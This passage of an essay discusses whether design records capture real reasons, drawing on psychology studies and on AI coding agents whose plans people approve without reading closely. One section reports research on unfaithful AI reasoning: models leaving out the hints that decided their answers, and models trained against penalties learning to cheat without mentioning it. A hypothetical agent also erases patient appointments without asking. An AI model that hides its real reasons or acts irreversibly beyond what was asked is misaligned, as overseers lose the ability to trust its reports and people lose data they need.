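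When a reader can refuse a change, the person who records the reasons also benefits from recording them, unlike in the situation Grudin described. A Linux contributor who explains a change wants it accepted, perhaps this week, and a PEP author also wants the proposal accepted. Both get something for their effort whether or not a stranger ever reads the explanation. The power to refuse isn't enough, though. Maintainers of the five Java projects can also turn down contributions, and many unexplained changes got in. The reader also has to care about the reason and be willing to delay the work to get it.

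Southern California Edison does not fit this explanation neatly. Its environmental staff used QuestMap for ten years, and their reward seems to have been better meetings rather than someone's approval. So either a gatekeeper or a useful discussion can reward the writer quickly. Many teams drop early the forms that spread without much of either, such as the ADR that a developer writes alone after the decision.

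The software records that lasted also don't need ongoing rewriting. Commit messages, finished PEPs and superseded ADRs all keep their old text. By contrast, the paper network in Heidelberg and some of the shared maps at NYNEX became unmanageable as they grew.

Leaving the text alone means the reader has to work out whether an old reason still holds. The clinic's programmer can do that quite easily if the record has a date and names the insurer and the contract, because she then knows to ask the office manager whether the clinic still works with that insurer.

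## Is a recorded reason the real reason?

The office manager can confirm that the clinic still works with the insurer, but not that the team chose 30 days because of the insurer's rule. A record may be current and easy to find and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. People may not know why they made a choice, may be unable to put what they know into words, or may make their explanation neater for its readers.

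### People may not know why they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

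In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say Tide. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the chance of a related answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead someone to that choice, rather than remembering how they decided. The reason they give is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. On this view, a designer who writes "insurer's dispute period" may well be correct, because insurers' rules are the kind of thing that determines retention periods. She is more likely to miss an influence that nobody would think to list, such as hearing one option first.

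People can also mistake an effect of their judgment for its cause. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and so found his accent and appearance irritating, but they insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. Someone filling in a QOC table could likewise mark an option down on every criterion because she already dislikes it, then cite those marks as her reasons.

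Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could observe the decision as they made it. This objection may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a decision record much, because the record is supposed to contain the cause.

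*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to make people explain choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter secretly handed over the other picture. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those that came to light later. Independent raters judged the reasons for the wrong pictures to be as detailed and confident as the reasons for the right ones. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had.

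Many of those people may have noticed more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but could identify 84% once the researchers had explained the trick. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had let pass. Ten people never objected, mostly because they took the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight of them said they had still given reasons for the picture in front of them. In a second experiment, with faces, people later identified only 43% of the swaps, so they probably missed some. A study in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar pattern. Its 32 participants reported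 17% of swaps immediately, but three-quarters of the participants had mentioned a problem by the time the researchers asked about it afterwards.

This is only partly reassuring to a reader of design records. People seem to know their own choices better than the original experiment suggested, but they will also give reasons for a choice they know isn't theirs when a reason seems to be expected, and an empty box labelled "reason" might create that expectation.

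People can also be quite accurate about what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with each option described by nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. A sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid to be accurate, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

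These participants saw the features in a table, much like the criteria in QOC. Designers who set out their criteria while choosing may therefore report their reasons more accurately than those who explain a choice afterwards. But the participants knew from the start to watch how they chose, and they had 100 similar choices to learn from, whereas a clinic sets its retention period only once.

### What people know may not go into words

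The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about knowledge that people have but can't express. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle. He can say that he knows how to ride, but not how he keeps his balance. According to Polanyi, a skilled person relies on many details while attending to something larger, and focusing on one of those details by itself destroys its meaning. McCall's architecture students, who stopped explaining themselves once they began to draw, may have been in this position.

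In *Design rationale*, Horner and Atwood count tacit knowledge among the things designers unintentionally leave out. They write that explaining a design to colleagues can bring out some of this knowledge, but only the part relevant to the problem at hand, and a later reader may need something else.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought the difficulty was central to programming. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two groups working on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and Group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different machine. Group A gave Group B the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

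Group B was highly motivated and had the reasons in writing. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documents and would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but accumulated additions had made it ineffective.

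Naur says that group A had a *theory* of the program, meaning the knowledge that lets someone do a thing well and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. Group B lacked the ability to see that a new demand resembled something the design could already handle. He argues that nobody can reduce this ability to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria they use to recognise a face or a tune. He therefore treats documents as secondary. He calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. A new team can revive it only by rebuilding the theory.

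Naur's argument rests on a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. These cases don't show that the documents were worthless, because group B finished its compiler and nobody knows how it would have done with only the advice. Bratthall's experiment, in which a written rationale helped people with one of two systems, suggests that documents can convey part of a theory.

The insurer's rule behind the clinic's decision is easy to write down. It is harder to record the office manager's sense, from years of dealing with patients, of how long they will put up with the clinic keeping something they deleted. She might write "patients accept a month", which records her conclusion without the experience behind it. If the clinic later lets patients delete messages to their doctor, a programmer with the record can't tell whether a month is acceptable for those too, though the manager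 probably could. So the record is likely to leave out the basis for weighing one consideration against another, as do the lines in a QOC diagram.

### Tidying the story for the reader

Even designers who know their reasons and can express them may write down neater ones. Parnas and Clements recommend this in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986).

Parnas and Clements argue that nobody has ever derived a program step by step from a statement of what it must do. Clients don't know exactly what they want. Partway through, programmers learn facts that invalidate earlier decisions, then change as little as they can to save work. Some start with a favourite idea they want to try, and others reuse old software because it is cheap. Even a small textbook example shows what its author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

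They advise following the ideal process as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced. They defend this by comparing it with mathematics. A first proof is often tortuous, and mathematicians publish a simpler one found later, because readers need to know whether the theorem is true, not how somebody discovered it. Likewise, people who read about a program want to understand it, and a true history full of false starts would make that harder.

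Parnas and Clements record every alternative they considered, why they considered it and why they rejected it, which is more than Nygard's template for decision records asks for. But when a design changes, they rewrite the documents as if the new design had been the plan all along. If the clinic moved from 30 days to 60, its documents would describe a 60-day service and might list 30 days as a rejected alternative. Nygard would leave the old record as it was and mark it superseded.

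As evidence, they describe a requirements document for a Navy aircraft's software that testers and maintainers were still using years after the software went into service. That document sets out what the software must do, so it is better evidence for the value of careful documentation in general than for the value of reconstructed reasons.

Still, their argument holds for understanding and maintenance. Suppose the programmer who copied the figure of 30 from an earlier project, and learned of the insurer's rule afterwards, writes "insurer's dispute period" as his reason. The record is false as history, but the next programmer, who wants to shorten the period, learns from it that the rule exists. If she had read only that he copied the number, she might have felt free to change it.

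This works because the rule is real. If there were no such rule and the first programmer wrote "standard retention period" out of embarrassment about copying, later programmers would respect a standard that doesn't exist. "Copied from the last project, no particular reason" would have been more useful to them. A reconstructed record also has to include every constraint that still matters, even those the writer would rather not mention.

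A reconstruction is much less useful for assigning responsibility. Suppose a patient complains that the clinic kept an appointment she had deleted, and a regulator asks whether anybody considered her privacy. The record lists privacy as an objection to keeping the data, but the programmer thought of it only while filling in the document. The regulator could then wrongly conclude that the clinic had weighed privacy before deciding to keep the data.

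The same record would hide an error of judgment. If the programmer habitually copies numbers between projects, a copied number will eventually break a rule, but a manager reading his records would see only well-founded decisions. The comparison with mathematics fails here because a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but can't tell from a polished document whether the team thought about the insurer before choosing. Horner and Atwood similarly argue that analysing how a design came about requires an accurate account of the process, and that even then the recorded decisions may not have caused the result.

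A log can help here even though it doesn't record reasons. If the version history shows that the setting was already 30 one week before anyone mentioned the insurer, the insurer can't have been the cause.

### Does an AI's written reasoning do better?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a coding agent's plan usually gives reasons for its steps. A *faithful explanation* gives the actual cause of a decision, not just a plausible one. Researchers test for faithfulness much as Nisbett and Wilson did, by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

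Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment shows that pages of relevant reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

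In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps of a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the shoppers, the model gave the explanation most people would expect.

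Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that a model uses to compute an answer from reasoning that only rationalises one. When a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, models struggled to keep what they were doing out of the text. This suggests that some of the reasons in a plan deserve more trust than others. An agent that compares three contracts to find the longest dispute period probably has to write the comparison down. It can produce "30 days" without any working, because that number is a common default, so a reason given for it deserves less trust.

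Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had reported a similar effect in a deliberate experiment, in which a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. People respond to a similar pressure when they leave awkward reasons out of a record because someone might hold those reasons against them.

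People can rerun an AI's decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a design team's meeting. Suppose the clinic's agent proposes erasing appointments after 30 days "to match the insurer's dispute period". The manager can give it the same task several more times with a contract that allows 60 days for disputes. If it keeps proposing 30, the contract probably didn't determine the number. The reruns show what the agent tends to do, though not exactly what happened in the original run.

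### Reports and commitments

All these doubts concern reports about the past, such as "We chose 30 days because of the insurer", which can be false. "We want to be able to answer the insurer, and to hold patients' data no longer than that takes" is a statement of intent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought.

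When the manager signs the statement of intent, it works like the shopping list. It commits the clinic even if she was tired and mainly wanted the meeting to end. A colleague who finds year-old deleted appointments still in the database can point to the statement and ask for their removal, without having to find out what the manager was thinking. The statement also makes somebody responsible for the aim from then on, which a tidied history can't do.

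This avoids much of the doubt but not all, because people can be unsure of what they want as well as why they chose it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with statements on moral questions, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime. A glued slip of paper then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. Even where people had chosen the most extreme rating, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

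*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar study during a Swedish election campaign, in which people detected no more than 22% of the changes to their answers on political issues. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment in Argentina. People there were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't object to them, and their voting intentions did not change, unlike in Sweden. As with the photographs, some people may have noticed more than they said, though Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave their participants several chances to mention it.

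These results suggest that people may adopt whatever views are attributed to them in a document. If someone else drafts the manager's statement of intent and gets it slightly wrong, she may read it a month later and defend it. The risk is probably greatest for general principles. Politically active people in the park caught more reversals of statements about current issues than of abstract statements, so the manager might notice a mistake about the insurer sooner than a mistake about how much privacy matters. A survey answer also has no consequences for the respondent, whereas colleagues act on a commitment, and the manager is likely to hear about it when they do something she doesn't want.

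Naur's problem also remains, because no statement of intent covers every case. If a dispute over an appointment is still open on the thirtieth day, the clinic's statement makes it clear that the appointment should be kept until the dispute ends, whereas the number alone would have led to its erasure. But if a patient asks for immediate erasure because her former husband can see her account, the statement doesn't settle whether her safety outweighs the insurer's claim. The manager has to decide, and by deciding she works out more exactly what the clinic wants.

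A record can separate these kinds of sentence. A reader can check "the insurer may dispute a charge for 30 days" against the contract, and can hold the clinic to "no longer than that takes". She should be more cautious about "we chose 30 days because of the insurer", especially if somebody wrote it after the decision.

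## What is there to record when an AI proposes and a person approves?

The people who built capture systems assumed that the intent behind a design was already in somebody's head, and they tried to record it. A design team does have reasons for its choices, though it may later forget them or tidy them up. But when a person approves a plan written by an AI agent, that person may never have thought about most of the choices in it, so part of the intent doesn't exist until someone asks about it.

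Suppose nobody at the clinic wrote the note about the insurer. The booking service keeps deleted appointments for 30 days, and the office manager has noticed that its database bill is rising. She asks a coding agent to "reduce storage". The agent examines the program and proposes a nine-step plan. Most of the steps compress old files or remove duplicates, but step 6 is to erase appointments as soon as a patient deletes them. The manager answers "go ahead", and the agent carries out all nine steps. Three weeks later the insurer disputes a charge, and the clinic has no appointment record to reply with.

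The session log contains the user's request, the AI's whole plan and the user's answer, but the only reason in it for why the clinic stopped keeping deleted appointments is that this saved space.

### Four parts of an approved plan

An approved plan combines four things, each of which leaves a different trace: what the person contributed, what the agent chose without being asked, what the person examined, and what the person approved.

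| Part | At the clinic | What the session log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Brought by the manager | A goal (a smaller bill) and limits she didn't mention, such as being able to answer the insurer | The goal, in two words |
| Chosen by the agent unasked | Immediate erasure, and which files to compress | Whatever the plan mentions |
| Examined by the manager | Perhaps the first few steps | Almost nothing |
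| Approved by the manager | All nine steps | "Go ahead", and the time |

People often don't tell the AI about constraints. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) describes pairs of designers who could use an AI model while they worked. The pairs commonly told the model something about the requirements, but only four pairs told it about constraints and decisions they had settled outside the chat. The manager at the clinic may know the insurer's rule but not connect it with a request about storage.

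Other limits don't exist yet. Perhaps nobody at the clinic has ever considered whether a patient who deletes an appointment by mistake should be able to get it back. Immediate erasure means the patient can't, but the manager would have to form an opinion on the question before anyone could record it.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an *implicit assumption* as a choice by an AI model that the request doesn't state, that the finished code acts on, and that has at least one alternative which would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. Step 6 meets all three conditions, since the agent could have saved space by compressing more files without changing the 30 days. Wu examined AI-written code for 180 ambiguous programming tasks and found at least two such assumptions in every case, and 3.8 on average. Precise requests would presumably produce fewer. But a request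 to change a whole booking service leaves far more unspecified than a request for one function, and Wu found four assumptions in a seven-line function that looks for two numbers with a given sum.

By one measure, people do keep control of the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This is only partly reassuring, because the same choice can count as either kind. Erasing appointments at once is a method to someone trying to save space, but for the clinic it is a policy about what it owes to patients and to the insurer.

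The hardest part to recover is what the person examined. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who develop software with coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, so a quick approval isn't necessarily careless. But checking the code afterwards would not have helped the clinic, because the code did exactly what step 6 described.

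The manager's "go ahead" shows that she let this version of the plan proceed, and the clinic has to answer for the result. It doesn't show that she read step 6, knew of an alternative or preferred immediate erasure to keeping the data for 30 days, so it isn't evidence of any reason for the decision. Felder and colleagues treat acceptance as permission for a particular proposal, not as a guarantee that the plan is sound or that the code will follow it. In their experiment, the agents failed to carry out nine of the 51 requests that participants had added to plans and that the researchers could check afterwards.

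A decision record made from the clinic's log might read "Erase deleted appointments at once. Approved by the office manager." Both sentences are true, but a programmer who found them a year later would probably conclude that the clinic had considered the matter and no longer needed the data. She might refuse to restore the 30-day retention period. An accurate entry would read "Proposed by the agent to save space; approved as one step of nine; nobody discussed it." Felder and colleagues recommend recording where each commitment in a plan came from, which would at least separate the manager's requirements from the agent's guesses.

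### Intent debt when nobody had the intent

Storey's idea of *intent debt*, a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons, covers some of this problem. She locates intent debt in documents that are missing or out of date. She distinguishes it from *technical debt*, which is messy code that makes a system hard to change, and from *cognitive debt*, which is a team's loss of shared understanding.

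A team can have intent debt even when everybody on it understands what they are doing and why. When a practitioner asked Storey how that could be, she replied in *The Missing Stop Sign* (2026) by comparing such a team to the Irish crossroads of her childhood, which had no stop signs. Local drivers knew who had the right of way, so the missing signs did no harm until somebody arrived from out of town. A small team can manage without written reasons for as long as its members can ask each other. A coding agent that starts a new session without knowing what the team knows is like the driver from out of town, and agents do this far more often than new colleagues join.

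In Storey's example the locals know the rule, but after the manager's "go ahead", nobody at the clinic could explain immediate erasure, because nobody there had chosen it for a reason. Interviewing the people who were present would not supply one later. Storey advises recording intent at the moment of decision because it is hard to recover afterwards, and here that was also the only time a question could have changed what happened. In *The Intent Debt* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani calls intent debt the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for you. An agent with access to the contract could have found the insurer's rule, but it could not have found out how the manager would weigh that rule against a smaller bill.

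Storey also reports that some practitioners see no point in documenting intent. They think it doesn't matter how a system came to be, and that a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know. The clinic's case partly supports them. The agent's reason for step 6 was that erasing data saves space, which any later reader could guess. But nobody could reconstruct the insurer's rule from the software, so the clinic needs a record of that rule much more than of the agent's arguments for each step.

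### How often do people approve what an agent proposes?

Approval rates depend heavily on what the agent asks for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of its plans. Felder and colleagues cite a higher approval rate, 82%, for plans in HULA, which requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes any code.

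People evidently argue with plans at least some of the time. A rejection may only be a request for changes, after which the user approves the new version. The user has then examined part of the plan, though not necessarily the part that matters. The manager might send the nine steps back because she wants to keep the original files, then approve a revised plan in which step 6 is unchanged. None of these rates measures how much of an approved plan anyone read. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, participants were paid and knew that researchers were recording them, yet in seven of 32 planning sessions they approved the plan without a comment, question or request for a change.

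People do much of their checking after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that as users gain experience, they let the agent proceed without approving each step but interrupt it more often. So the absence of an explicit approval doesn't mean that nobody was watching. These objections are worth recording because they show what a person cared about enough to mention. But people object to what they can see, so a booking page that looks wrong will provoke a complaint the same day, while nobody notices missing appointments until the insurer writes.

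### Asking for a decision instead of logging one

*Logging* stores whatever people happen to say, while *elicitation* means asking them for a decision or a reason. Logging can be automatic and require almost no effort, but the clinic's log couldn't contain the insurer's rule because nobody mentioned it. If the agent had asked, "Does the clinic ever need an appointment after a patient has deleted it?", the manager would probably have remembered the insurer. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask users for clarification, even as they worked alone for longer.

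*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* describes the most direct test of what happens when an agent asks. With Aporia, a programmer works through these steps.

1. She types a goal, such as controlling who can see what on a page.
2. The agent shows her yes/no questions about the design, five at a time. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.
3. She answers or dismisses each question, and can add a comment.
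4. Her answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where she can also enter decisions the agent didn't ask about.
5. The agent turns each decision into tests, then writes the program and runs the tests against it.

The format comes from QOC. The agent's questions are the Questions, yes and no are the Options, and the arguments supply the Criteria. But the agent now does the unbundling, classifying, naming and structuring that took so much of Sutcliffe and Ryan's designers' attention. The programmer also benefits from her answers within minutes, because the agent builds what she asked for. In most of the older systems, her answers would only have produced a record for somebody else to use.

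Eight students and six professional engineers, all programmers, took part in the study. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, which wrote a plan for them to review and only occasionally asked a question. Both tools used the same AI model, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and the tasks. The tasks were to add features to a program that manages papers submitted to a conference. One feature controlled which users could see which information about a paper, and the other gave organisers a ranked list of suitable reviewers.

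Afterwards, without looking at the program, the participants described the rules it now followed, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. For example, one participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the paper itself. Of the rules participants described, 4.7% contradicted the code with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants described about eleven rules on average with Aporia and about ten with Claude Code, so they averaged roughly half a mistake each with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code.

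They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted every answer to a question as a decision, including a careless yes. The researchers also had to judge how to divide people's messages to Claude Code into separate decisions. The comparison of descriptions with code is better evidence, since a person can't get a rule right just by clicking.

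Participants' comments help explain the difference. Nine said that Aporia had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Several who had used Claude Code began to doubt their design only when the researchers' questionnaire asked them to explain it. One realised then that they had approved the plan too hastily. Aporia's questions prompted this kind of reflection before the agent wrote any code, whereas the questionnaire came too late to be of use.

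The study found no significant difference in workload between the tools. With 14 people, only a large difference would probably have shown up, so the questions may still have added some work. The sample was also too small, and the tasks too short, to show how people would respond to such questions over months of work. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with many open decisions, and they don't claim that the method suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug. They also changed several things at once, so the improvement could have come from the questions, the Decision Bank or both.

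The study included no later readers, so it can't show whether the Decision Bank would help someone who had to change the program a year afterwards. The researchers also didn't measure whether the programs did what their users would have wanted on reflection. For example, the office manager could describe immediate erasure accurately and still have forgotten the insurer.

Aporia is also better at eliciting decisions than reasons. A programmer has to answer yes or no, but the comment is optional, and the agent writes the arguments on the screen. If the clinic recorded these arguments as its rationale, it would have a plausible justification that might have had nothing to do with the programmer's answer. The arguments and the links to code can also influence the answer. One participant would normally have said no to a question about limiting the number of reviewers, but said yes after seeing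 that the program already had a limit. That may have been a sensible reason to switch, or the participant may have deferred to a number that an earlier programmer picked for no reason. A "yes" in the Decision Bank doesn't show which happened.

### Showing people the agent's assumptions

An agent can also state what it has assumed and leave the person to object. Wu prefers this to asking in advance, because a stated assumption tells the person what the model actually did, while a clarifying question concerns something that might matter. Stating assumptions also takes none of the person's time before the work begins. But the model has to notice its own assumptions. In Wu's tests, the best openly available model scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 would mean finding every assumption, describing each correctly, and listing no false ones.

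Felder and colleagues tried a version of this before any code existed. Their program, Waypoint, separates a plan's assumptions from its decisions, gives the evidence for each assumption, and lists the options the agent rejected and the documents it could not reach. For the clinic, a line like "Assumption: nobody needs an appointment after deletion. No evidence found" would have been much harder to overlook than step 6.

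Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They made 54 comments or requests without Waypoint and 83 with it. Corrections and additions to what the software should do rose from 7 to 15, while requests about the plan's layout fell from 12 to 7. In one task, which was close to the clinic's problem, developers had to let users of a bookmark manager recover deleted bookmarks, and automatic clean-up was optional. One participant asked for a 30-day period with a display of the days remaining, and the agent built both. The record shows that the 30-day figure came from the participant, but not why they chose it.

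Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, versus 3.38). But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the program and the plan, though the quiz may have been too short to detect a modest gain in understanding. Still, a well-organised plan may make people more willing to approve it without making them much better informed, in which case a record of their confidence would be misleading.

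Some researchers want the agent to challenge people more actively. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) introduces Sdlicit, a system that questions an engineer's assumptions while helping to write requirements and decision records. The engineer has to state an intent and defend it before any code exists. Automatic tests found 85.6 links between the resulting documents, compared with 15.8 for a conventional workflow. More links may help readers navigate the documents, but they are not evidence that engineers thought harder or that the documents describe what the engineers want.

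### Which decisions need a person?

No one can answer a question about every choice an agent makes, so somebody has to decide which choices to ask about. Van Heesch and colleagues asked 22 practitioners and researchers about this at a software conference in July 2026. The group agreed that AI could prepare and compare the options, but that people should still make the main decisions about a system's structure, write the rules that agents must follow, and remain responsible for results. One participant said that "the AI did it" should never be the explanation for a mistake.

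For everything else, they proposed a test called criticality, which combines how uncertain a decision is with how hard it would be to change later. One participant would accept proposals without fully understanding them if the possible damage was limited. These views come from a single 90-minute discussion among a group of mostly academics, and they describe what people think they should do. Still, an agent can often apply the second part of the test without knowing anything about the clinic. Unlike compressing a file, which is usually reversible, erasing a patient's appointment can't be undone, so the agent should ask about step 6 even if it has never heard of the insurer.

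The question also has to reach someone who can answer it. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees described a plan that a network restriction made impossible, and that restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". If a programmer rather than the office manager had been running the clinic's agent, she might have answered a question about deleted appointments quickly and confidently but incorrectly.

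### Would more questions produce careless answers?

People who face too many questions may stop thinking about them, and the record would then fill with decisions that nobody made. Van Heesch and colleagues call this *fly-by approval* and compare it to dismissing cookie notices. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees described being trained by repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Even in Aporia's short sessions, one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

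Anthropic measured the effect with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request on each tester's screen with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which is consistent with the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

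But those requests differ from design questions. Nearly all of them are for routine commands that should be approved, so people learn that reading them is a waste of time. The same company's users reject plans thirteen times as often. With Aporia, people answered many more questions than they did with Claude Code and ended up with a more accurate idea of their program. The objection therefore limits how many questions an agent can usefully ask, but it isn't a reason to give up on elicitation. Several of Aporia's participants found some questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious, and a year of such questions might well teach people to click yes without reading here too.

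The choice of questions affects which decisions the manager actually considers. Suppose she will think carefully about ten questions and say yes to the rest. If the agent asks 40 in random order, including one about deleted appointments, there is a 25% chance that she will think carefully about that one. If it asks only the ten that seem most important, she will think carefully about deleted appointments whenever that question is among them. The short list is better as long as the agent has more than a 25% chance of including that question, and even a crude rule such as "ask before erasing anything" would always include it.

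The wording of the question matters too. "Shall I erase deleted appointments at once to save storage?" invites a yes from someone who wants to save storage. "What might the clinic still need a deleted appointment for?" can't be answered with yes or no, and the answer would contain the reason. Aporia's designers tried questions that required written answers but found that these overloaded people, so they settled on yes/no questions. The clinic's agent could use yes/no questions for most of its choices and ask for a sentence in the manager's own words only before a step it can't undo.

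## Do people give real reasons when they are required to?

The clinic could require a reason by stopping the agent from erasing anything until the manager enters one. It would then matter less that she gains nothing from writing it, because she couldn't continue her work otherwise. Many hospitals already do something similar when a doctor overrides a computer's warning about a drug, and researchers can check some of the reasons against patients' charts.

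### Overriding a medication warning

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns of interactions. If the doctor overrides the warning rather than cancelling the order, the software may prompt for a reason. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists several uses for these reasons. Having to give one may make the doctor reconsider. The reason can also show the pharmacist that the doctor knew about the risk, help the hospital find useless warnings, and serve as evidence if a patient is harmed and alleges malpractice.

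Wright and colleagues collected data from ten American health care organisations, whose clinicians saw about 3.1 million interaction warnings in 2016 and overrode 91% of them. Requiring a reason clearly produces more entries. Two organisations required one and got it every time, while clinicians at the other eight gave a reason for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

Many of those entries are worth little. Seven of the ten organisations offered menu options that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one menu for every kind of warning. Clinicians chose an irrelevant option almost 85,000 times, about 4% of the times they gave a reason. The true share of careless answers must be higher, because the records don't show whether a doctor who clicked "will monitor" meant it.

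*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 38% of them. For another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert.

A compulsory question can also come too early. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor had to accept its advice, put it off or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Another 15% of the time they chose "remind me next visit", which required no reason, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge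 that doctors may have done this to avoid giving one.

### Checking the reasons against the chart

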